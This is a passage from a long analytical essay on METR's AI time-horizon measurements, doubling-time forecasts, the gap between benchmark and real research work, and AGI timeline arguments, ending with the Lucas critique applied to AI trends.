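The revision made recent progress look faster because it lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties from the old ones, since it has no rigid rule for choosing tasks.

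The estimated doubling time depends even more on the period measured than on the task set. On both sets, later start dates give shorter doubling times, as we would expect if progress sped up when reasoning models appeared in 2024. But the shortest periods contain the fewest models, so their trends are the least certain.

Other measures give some evidence that the acceleration is real. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checkable tasks are plentiful. It finds none on WeirdML V2, which tests models in a setup that recent training had not focused on. But that test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change would be easy to miss.

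METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also adds more open-ended tasks, on which models are weaker when the work calls for judgment. The reported doubling time is about 3.6 months (110 days), or a tenfold increase every year, which is between the two January figures for recent years. Because the tasks changed again, the doubling times alone don't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down since January.

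### A year ahead from Claude Opus 4.5

The January figures are enough for a simple forecast. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and its horizon on the revised tasks was 320 minutes. After d days with a doubling time of D days, the best horizon should be

320 minutes × 2^(d/D).

For example, when d = 365 and D = 196, this is 320 × 2^1.86, or about 1,160 minutes. The table gives the forecasts in hours for three later dates, and METR's estimates for the two leading models it measured in the meantime, Claude Opus 4.6 (from February 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (from April).

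| | February 2026 | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days | 6.9 | 8.6 | 19 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 7.8 | 10.8 | 37 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 9.4 | 15 | 92 |
| METR's estimate | 12 | About 16 | |

The fastest trend came closest both times, though it was still slightly too slow. But the February result can't rule out the slower trends, because all three forecasts fall inside METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

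Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, put the time horizon of the best models available in November at 30 to 40 hours, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. That is close to the middle trend's forecast of 37 hours. However, Todd inferred his estimate from Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, using the past relation between such an index and time horizons, so it is another extrapolation and cannot confirm the first. By contrast, starting from 16 hours in April and doubling every 3.6 months gives nearly 70 hours by late November.

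After a second year the forecasts differ widely. By November 2027 the slow trend gives about 70 hours, or less than two working weeks, while the fast trend gives about 1,570 hours, or nine months of full-time work.

### Measurement near the top of the scale

To estimate an AI's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the AI can do and some that it can't. As AI improved, METR began to run out of tasks that were too hard. It estimated that 19 of the software tasks in its set would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When an AI succeeds at most of the hardest tasks, the results set a lower limit on its ability but hardly any upper limit. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy." In May, METR added Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing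 tasks.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that people were making too much of this. He objected that Mythos had exhausted the tasks only at the 50% success level, and that there was still plenty of room at 80% or 95%. This is correct, so METR could still have used the old tasks to test forecasts of the 80% horizon, which was about four hours for Mythos. That doesn't help with the 50% horizon, which most forecasts refer to. The 80% trend has so far risen at a similar rate to the 50% trend.

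#### Choices that move the horizon

When there are few hard tasks, small decisions in the analysis have large effects. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. An extra term in the calculation had made all the curves slightly too shallow, and removing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable changes on Opus 4.6:

- *Leaving out public tasks.* About 15% of the tasks are available online, so a developer could have trained on them. Without them, the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on them. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks of a kind that Opus 4.6 does especially well.
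- *Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success.* This improves the AI's record, but the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on very easy tasks force the fitted curve to be shallow, and a shallow curve takes longer to fall to 50%. Without those failures the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.
- *Capping all tasks at eight hours.* This reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%.

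Most of these results stay within METR's confidence interval, but the interval is wide, so this is weak evidence that the estimate is precise. METR considers the choice of tasks a greater source of uncertainty than any of these decisions.

The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. METR calculates that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to have times that are too high, so METR has probably overestimated the length of most of them, and therefore the horizons of the best AIs.

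METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the data, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. By this estimate, the leading models' horizons would be about 30% lower without the noise, but any reduction from 0% to 60% was plausible.

#### Why the doubling time is sturdier

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis published on November 29, tested how much the uncertainty in these times matters. It carried the uncertainty through to the final results and also included people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. Including them raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

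The two results are compatible because a doubling time depends only on ratios. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon is twice as long, and the line on the chart moves up without getting steeper. The slope changes only if the error is larger for long tasks than for short ones.

ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, an error of this kind that the available data cannot rule out. If the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the four-minute ones, the long tasks would take 16 hours at the slower group's speed. The rise from four minutes would then involve 7.9 doublings instead of 6.9, and the true doubling time would be about 13% shorter than METR's. If the times for the longest tasks were overestimated, the true doubling time would be longer than METR's.

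A doubling of task length may also add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

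The flat stretch could have inflated the trend since 2023, which starts with GPT-4 at about four minutes, but it can't explain the recent acceleration and probably hides part of it. If AI had gained ability at a steady rate, the horizon should have grown quickly up to half an hour and more slowly after that. On METR's revised figures, the horizon doubled about every 174 days between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then about every 113 days from there to Opus 4.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of one hour, so the faster growth came after the flat stretch.

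### Forecasts against outcomes

METR's first trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months, underestimated progress in the year to February 2026. In February 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. The trend predicted about 3.4 hours a year later, but METR measured 12 hours. On that trend, AI would not have reached 12 hours until January 2027.

METR's original report had also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. That range implied a task length of 5 to 14 hours by February 2026, and the result fell within it. However, only six data points supported the faster rate. In Farmer and Lafond's study of past technologies, longer records gave better forecasts. Here the full six-year record gave a worse forecast than its last year or so, as we should expect if a new trend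 began in 2024.

*METR Time Horizons*, written after the January revision, estimated that task length was growing tenfold a year but forecast that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing power. The doubling time reported in November still corresponds to tenfold annual growth, so there is no sign of a slowdown yet, but the forecast period has another year left.

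#### Predictions that were too fast

Extrapolating from the most recent months can also mislead. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding reasonably compelling arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. They did expand it, but GPT-5 was released that month with a horizon of two to three and a half hours, depending on the task set. Greenblatt concluded that progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no large jumps. METR first measured a horizon above eight hours with Opus 4.6, six months after GPT-5.

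*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, was further off. On a scale like METR's, it projected that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027, tasks that take them more than a year. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is about one working week. The scenario was still right that AI would improve very quickly, and the group has since revised its forecasts.

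#### The Wharton S-curve

In February 2026 the Wharton team that Alexander later criticized made the opposite mistake. METR had argued that if its trend is an S-curve, the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, is still far away. The Wharton researchers fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the inflection point had already passed. They also proposed a model in which basic abilities and reasoning improve at separate rates, which led them to expect an inflection point soon. They said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

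The logistic fit could still be tested. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so if AI had already passed that point, the ceiling was less than twice the current horizon. GPT-5.2, the leading model in METR's data in early February, had a horizon of about six hours, so no later model should have reached 12 hours.

Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours that month. Its confidence interval went down to five hours, so a defender of the S-curve could have attributed the result to noise. That explanation became much harder to defend after METR estimated Mythos Preview at about 16 hours in May. METR does not fit logistic curves to the trend because early estimates of the ceiling are unreliable. The Wharton researchers were right that a good fit to past data does not show that exponential growth will continue, but the same caution applies at least as much to their own S-curve.

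#### Cotra's retraction

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the best AI agents would have a 50% horizon of about 24 hours at the end of the year. The forecast almost exactly matched the long-run trend, since doubling Opus 4.5's horizon every 196 days gives 22 hours by then.

Cotra withdrew the forecast within weeks, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Opus 4.6 had solved most of the longest tasks in METR's set at least once. AI agents had also made progress on a few very large but well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a compiler. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress.

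Todd's estimate for November is already above 24 hours, which suggests that the retraction was justified. The horizon was only one of Cotra's reasons for it. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon was too wide to refute the forecast, but the number of long tasks the model solved and the large software projects also supported retracting it.

#### Todd's scoring

Todd's essay *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* made a broader comparison in October 2026, scoring 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

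Even short-term forecasts had large errors. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd expected more from AI than most people did, but he predicted that models would score only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. They reached 94% by September.

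Todd's comparison is good evidence that progress was faster than most people expected. It is much weaker evidence that company leaders will forecast the next 18 months better than superforecasters. The forecasts all covered the same 18 months, and their outcomes largely share one cause, since better models score higher on mathematics, complete longer tasks and bring in more revenue.

#### What remains untested

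Over periods of about a year, forecasts that assumed continued exponential growth did better than the one clear prediction that growth was about to level off. Choosing the growth rate was harder than predicting that growth would continue. The long-run trend was too slow by a factor of more than three within a year, while the argument for a sudden jump in 2025 was too fast by a factor of at least two. A sensible forecast from January's data would therefore have covered at least 19 to 92 hours, and a wider range if it allowed for measurement error.

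None of these forecasts has been tested in a period when developers stopped increasing their use of computing power. The forecasts also concern tasks that a computer can score, and agents succeed less often at everyday research. For instance, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents inside the company succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March.

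Even a perfect forecast of the horizon would not give a date for AGI, because nobody knows what horizon AGI requires, or whether any horizon on such tasks would be enough. Suppose one forecaster thinks AGI requires a horizon of a working month, about 167 hours, and another thinks it requires a working year, about 2,000. These horizons are 3.6 doublings apart, so the forecasters' dates for AGI differ by ten and a half months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and by almost two years if it doubles every 196 days.

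## What test scores show about AGI and open-ended work

To get from METR's chart to a date for AGI, a forecaster needs three claims to be true:

- The best AI's score will keep rising.
- AI with a higher score can do more real work.
- Some score amounts to AGI.

The forecasts that METR's data have borne out are evidence for only the first claim, which can be true even when the second is false. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models scored higher than people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. In chess, the first two claims were true but the third was false. A program's rating is a good measure of how well it plays, and ratings rose until programs could beat every human player, but even the highest chess rating wouldn't make a program AGI.

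### The missing endpoint

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone, but they don't use trend lines to predict when it will arrive. Their team explains why in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page that accompanies the book. The team accepts that a line that has been straight for many years often stays straight for another year or two. But people usually want to know what an AI at a given point on the line will be able to do, and nobody can work that out in advance.

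Yudkowsky and Soares's team gives the example of perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity is another way of expressing the prediction error in scaling laws, so developers can estimate before training that a larger model will have a perplexity of, say, 9 instead of 10. But they have no formula for converting a perplexity of 9 into a chess rating, so they have to train the model and let it play. According to the team, developers also have no formula for predicting from perplexity whether a model will be able to kill everyone.

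A time horizon is easier to interpret than perplexity, because we know roughly what a person can do in an hour or a week. But we still don't know which horizon amounts to AGI, and people disagree even about whether models they already use qualify. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI." Two months earlier, Legg had called similar claims about AI premature.

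One reply is that an unknown endpoint may also be close. If we know a car's speed but not its destination, we can't rule out that it will arrive in ten minutes. Not knowing the endpoint is therefore a reason to doubt confident claims that AGI is far away, as well as confident claims that it is near.

A rough calculation shows how large the chance of an early arrival could be. Suppose the best AI has a horizon of 40 hours, which doubles every 3.6 months, and AGI requires a horizon somewhere between 40 hours and 80,000 hours, the length of a 40-year career. The upper limit is about 11 doublings away. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere among those doublings, AI has a 30% chance of crossing it within a year and is certain to cross it within a little over three years.

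Suppose there is also a 50% chance that no horizon on tasks like METR's would be enough for AGI. The chance of AGI within a year then falls to 15%, and the chance within three and a half years falls from 100% to 50%. The reply is correct that not knowing the endpoint leaves a real chance of a short timeline. But METR's chart supplies only the doubling time, so the range of possible thresholds and the 50% chance that no horizon is enough have to come from somewhere else.

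### What METR's horizon leaves out

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. The horizon only partly solves this problem. METR warns that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a professional's day of work, partly because the human completion times behind the horizon come from people who are new to the task.

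Nearly all the tasks also come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differed, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some field is 1,000 times shorter than in software, and both double every 3.6 months, that field is about ten doublings, or three years, behind.

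METR's tasks are also much tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of the differences. Automatic scoring restricts the form of the answer and leaves less room for value judgments. No task requires an AI to cooperate or compete with others, few require it to use a limited resource efficiently, and few penalize mistakes. METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its set. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR assessed the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

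An agent that can't complete a tidy version of a task will rarely complete the messy one, so a longer horizon on the benchmark removes an obstacle to AI replacing knowledge workers. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that we learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace a large share of them. Other obstacles may remain, though. Marcus gives the example of a two-hour film that nobody has seen before. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of about 16 hours doesn't show that it could watch the film and discuss the plot sensibly.

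### Naam's comparison with company data

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared benchmark-based horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Both companies had published how often AI agents succeed at tasks their staff assign. Naam calculated the task length at which the agents succeed 80% of the time, and how many times longer the benchmark-based estimate was. The last column below follows from the other two.

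| Company | 80% horizon on staff's tasks | Benchmark-based estimate is longer by | Implied benchmark-based horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | 33 times | 8.8 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41 times | 6.2 hours |

Naam extrapolates the benchmark-based horizons using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. However, the gap doesn't depend entirely on that rule. In the spring, METR measured an 80% horizon of about four hours for Mythos Preview, already 15 times Naam's October figure for OpenAI.

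Naam had also adjusted the OpenAI figure upward. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and their tools sometimes fail, so the raw success rates understate the agents' abilities. Naam says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change the overall conclusions much.

A larger difficulty is that the two kinds of horizon may measure human time differently. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field could be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. OpenAI uses estimates of how long a person would take. If those estimates assume a researcher who knows the work well, this difference accounts for up to a factor of ten in the gap. Naam replies, correctly, that the gaps are larger than tenfold, but the remainder would be only a factor of three or four. At METR's latest doubling time, AI time horizons grow fourfold in about seven months.

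#### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI reports that its agents' scores rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

We can check Naam's figure by fitting the same kind of curve that METR uses. If we treat the two ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, the October results imply an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This matches Naam's figure, although our calculation leaves out the upward adjustment. The match is only rough support, because two success rates on tasks of several hours are weak evidence about 15-minute tasks.

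We can also use the March results to check the growth rate. Naam claims that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon, from OpenAI's figures | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 50% horizon, from OpenAI's figures | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Any horizon that doubles every 3.6 months | | | 3.8 times |

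Naam's claim holds for the 80% horizon but is much weaker for the 50% horizon, which doubled about every five months. This rate is somewhat slower than METR's latest rate but faster than its long-run trend. On METR's tasks, the two horizons have grown at similar rates.

Impossible tasks could explain why the 50% and 80% horizons diverge on real work. If 15% of the tasks researchers assign are impossible, whatever their length, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. It could improve a great deal at long tasks while its 80% horizon barely moved. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but a small error in the estimated share of impossible tasks would change the 80% horizon considerably. The 50% horizon is therefore a safer measure of growth here.

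OpenAI warns that part of the rise in success rates may also come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The rates overstate the agents' improvement if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, and understate it if researchers began to delegate harder work. In September OpenAI reported that researchers were giving agents higher-level and longer tasks, which points toward the second possibility.

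For that earlier report, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Open-ended tasks probably had uncertain outcomes more often, so the published success rates may be too high for them. People had also intervened to help agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the preceding six months.

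Google's data cover a single period, so they can't show whether its agents are improving quickly or slowly.

#### Differences between kinds of work

AI agents' success at OpenAI also depends heavily on the kind of work. The following rates all come from OpenAI's November report, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* includes those for communication, analysis and infrastructure.

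| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Agents score lower on code than on communication, which is nearly the reverse of the order we would expect if only checkability mattered. The coding tasks may be longer, and a communication task may be as simple as a status update, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checkability. But it suggests that agents also struggle with large, unfamiliar systems, even when a computer could test the result.

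Naam's critics can point out that the agents are useful despite their low reliability. Infobae reports an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with OpenAI's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher many hours if its failures are easy to spot. This answers the suggestion that the agents are weak, but not Naam's main point that a benchmark horizon of many hours doesn't mean we can give an AI many hours of real work and expect it to finish.

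OpenAI's milestones have the same ambiguity. In September the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern," a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later its agents were completing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. Both statements can be true because the definition allows human direction and sets no minimum success rate.

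### Solving problems that nobody had solved

The second step of the inductive argument was that AI may do much worse on truly novel tasks, and in early 2025 there was good evidence for this. When researchers tested language models on a newly written mathematics contest, the best model scored 25% and all the others scored below 5%. Other researchers analyzed similar data and found that models regularly relied on familiar patterns and shortcuts instead of mathematical reasoning.

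AI has since solved problems that no person had. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He expected that the largest possible number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart in a plane would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

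These results overturn several earlier claims about the limits of language models. The models had no existing solutions to copy, so it is false that they can only reproduce answers people have already written down, or that they fail whenever a mathematical problem differs from those in their training data. It is also no longer plausible that they only match patterns and lack mathematical reasoning, unless "matching patterns" is defined to include whatever it takes to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If "novel" means only that nobody has done the task before, the second step of the argument is wrong for at least some very hard tasks.

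Narrower claims still hold. People had stated both problems precisely, decades or more than a century earlier, and experts could tell whether a proposed solution was right. Neither result shows that AI can decide which problem is worth solving. The Riemann proof was also not entirely Claude's work. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

Benson-Tilsen's test, whether mathematicians adopt new concepts from AI's work, may soon be easier to apply. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At 50 lines a page, this is still about 1,500 pages, but a team of mathematicians could realistically search it for new ideas. If they find concepts and use them elsewhere, that would be strong evidence against the claim that language models can't invent concepts. If the proof is an enormous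 combination of known techniques, Benson-Tilsen's view would survive a result that most people would have expected to refute it.

OpenAI researchers' accounts of two recent models, reported by Infobae, provide some evidence about where new ideas come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those working on the first stage of training credited every central idea to a person and said AI had only helped carry the ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had come up with the main idea alone but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change.

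Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. These are recollections from a small group, who may overrate or underrate their own part. But they are more relevant to AI research than a theorem is, because nobody had told the researchers which problem to solve. They show AI beginning to contribute ideas in one area but not yet in the other two.

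### METR's tests of judgment

Results in mathematics can't show how well AI does when nobody can check the answer quickly. METR has begun to test this directly. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes eight open-ended challenges, from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of how an adversary would behave. But the report also found that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a job that would take people weeks. A computer can check such a program by comparing its behavior with the original's.

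In November Kinniment and colleagues added two tasks that call for judgment and matter for automating AI research. For the first, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. But METR rates newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, since a design could be competent and still not be worth METR's time to build.

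The zero matters less if people rarely succeed either. Suppose METR's researchers would find one in 20 designs by human experts useful. If AI were equally good, a batch of ten AI designs would contain no useful ones about 60% of the time, and a batch of 100 would contain none less than 1% of the time. The change in METR's rating over the past year is therefore at least as informative as the zero, although a scale with so few levels is too coarse to measure how fast models are improving.

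For the second task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 before its release. Such datasets let a computer score judgment by comparing a model's ratings with reference ratings. This makes the results easy to repeat, but if the reference ratings come from people, a model with better judgment than the raters would lose points wherever it correctly disagreed with them.

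Infobae reports similar complaints from some OpenAI researchers, who say their agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work, which people have to review closely before using it at a larger scale. Another researcher said they had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in generating ideas for much longer.

### Whether the gap will close

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think human and organizational change will determine how fast AI affects society. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's results on open-ended tasks were no surprise, and that researchers need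 much more work of this kind to understand what AI can do.

The usual explanation for the gap is that reinforcement learning, the third stage of training, is much harder to apply when success is vague or takes years to confirm, such as when choosing a research direction. If this is the whole explanation, AI could become superhuman at every task whose results can be checked while its judgment improved slowly.

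Other people expect skill to carry over. Demski's argument that a model must eventually invent abstractions to keep getting better at proofs supports this view, and there is some newer evidence from robotics. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 is substantially better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it outperformed most AI systems built specifically for robots. This counts against LeCun's claim that acting in the world requires a different kind of system. It doesn't settle whether skill carries over to work that requires judgment, because success at a robot task, such as unscrewing a bottle cap, is easy to check.

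A third view is that AI's open-ended work improves about as fast as its checkable work, but from a lower starting point. METR's finding of similar trends at different levels in other fields supports this, as does the rise in its rating of the evaluation designs within a year.

The size of the gap today fits all three views, so the growth rate of AI's horizon on real work is what matters. The table starts from Naam's 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI in October 2026 and shows when that horizon would reach an eight-hour workday.

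| Doubling time on real work | Basis | Eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Same rate as on METR's tasks, so the gap stays constant | Spring 2028 |
| 5 months | Growth of OpenAI's 50% horizon since March | Late 2028 |
| 19 months | Growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon since March | Mid-2034 |

In the second row, the gap grows even though AI improves rapidly at real work. The horizon on METR's tasks would grow tenfold in a year and the horizon on real work about fivefold, so the ratio between them would nearly double. So Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could be right that the gap is growing, and AI could still reliably do a day's research work within about two years.

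Many forecasters have recently moved their dates earlier, mainly in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers that AI is already much better at AI research than he had realized and is improving faster, and he now expects AI to fully automate that research sooner. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, sees a substantial chance, though less than 50%, that a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. He would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless people acted to slow AI down.

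This evidence has the weakness that Naam describes. METR's estimate of the speedup applies to well-defined tasks, and METR warns that an index based on easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how much of it came from open-ended work. The report is a good reason to expect faster progress on checkable tasks. A forecaster who shortens an AGI timeline by the same amount has to assume that judgment is improving at a similar pace.

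An experiment inside an AI company could test that assumption. Developers could train a model further on only code and mathematics, then have people compare its evaluation designs or research plans from before and after the training. If the designs improved markedly, skill would be carrying over from code and mathematics to open-ended work. If they improved only after the model learned from thousands of designs graded by people, open-ended abilities would have to be trained one field at a time, only as fast as people could grade examples. METR can't tell these cases apart by testing finished models, because developers don't publish everything they trained them on.

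The graders would need to see a mix of human and AI designs without knowing which were which. They would also need enough of both to estimate how often people succeed, because the count of useful AI designs lacks that comparison.

Companies could publish two more series. The first is the success rate on real assignments, measured on a fixed mix of tasks so that changes in what researchers delegate don't affect it. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, this rate should fall further behind scores on checkable tasks over time. The second is the share of important research ideas that came from AI, with researchers recording the source of each idea before they know whether it worked. If that share rose in every area of research, with no special training for it, that would be strong evidence against a lasting gap.

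Even good tests of judgment will produce slow and noisy trends. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. It can take years to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing, and by then the model that chose it will be out of date.

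## When the causes of progress change

Forecasts such as a full day of research work by spring 2028 assume that AI's growth rate stays the same. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas explained why such an assumption can fail even after a long and regular record. He objected that economists advising governments measured how people had behaved under past policies and used the results to predict the effects of new ones. But people adjust their behavior to the policy, so a new policy can change the relation that the economists measured.

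The best-known case is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. US unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969, while inflation rose from 1% to 5.5%. Governments seemed able to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, but in 1975 both were high, with inflation at 9.1% and unemployment at 8.5%.

One explanation is that unemployment responds only to inflation that people don't expect. With invented numbers,

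unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

If unemployment is 5% and people expect 1% inflation but get 5%, employers mistake the general rise in prices for higher demand for their own products. They hire more workers, and unemployment falls to 3%. If the government keeps inflation at 5%, people come to expect it, and unemployment returns to 5%. Economists who had only seen unexpected inflation would have measured a real trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but it would disappear once a government relied on it. Oil prices also rose sharply in the 1970s, which makes it hard to test this explanation with data from that decade.

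To forecast across a change in conditions, we therefore need to know what the past trend depends on. AI scores rise over time because companies keep adding chips, money and researchers and keep improving their methods. The trend could change if one of these inputs stops growing, a new training method replaces the present one, AI speeds up AI research, or companies or governments deliberately slow that research down.

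### An input stops growing

A scaling law can remain accurate while the trend it produces slows down. In the earlier example, where α was 0.05, quadrupling computing power every year cuts the removable part of a model's error by about 7% a year. If computing power grew by only 50% a year, the cut would be 2%, so this part of progress would slow to less than a third of its old pace. Better algorithms would still help, although researchers need computing power to test those too.

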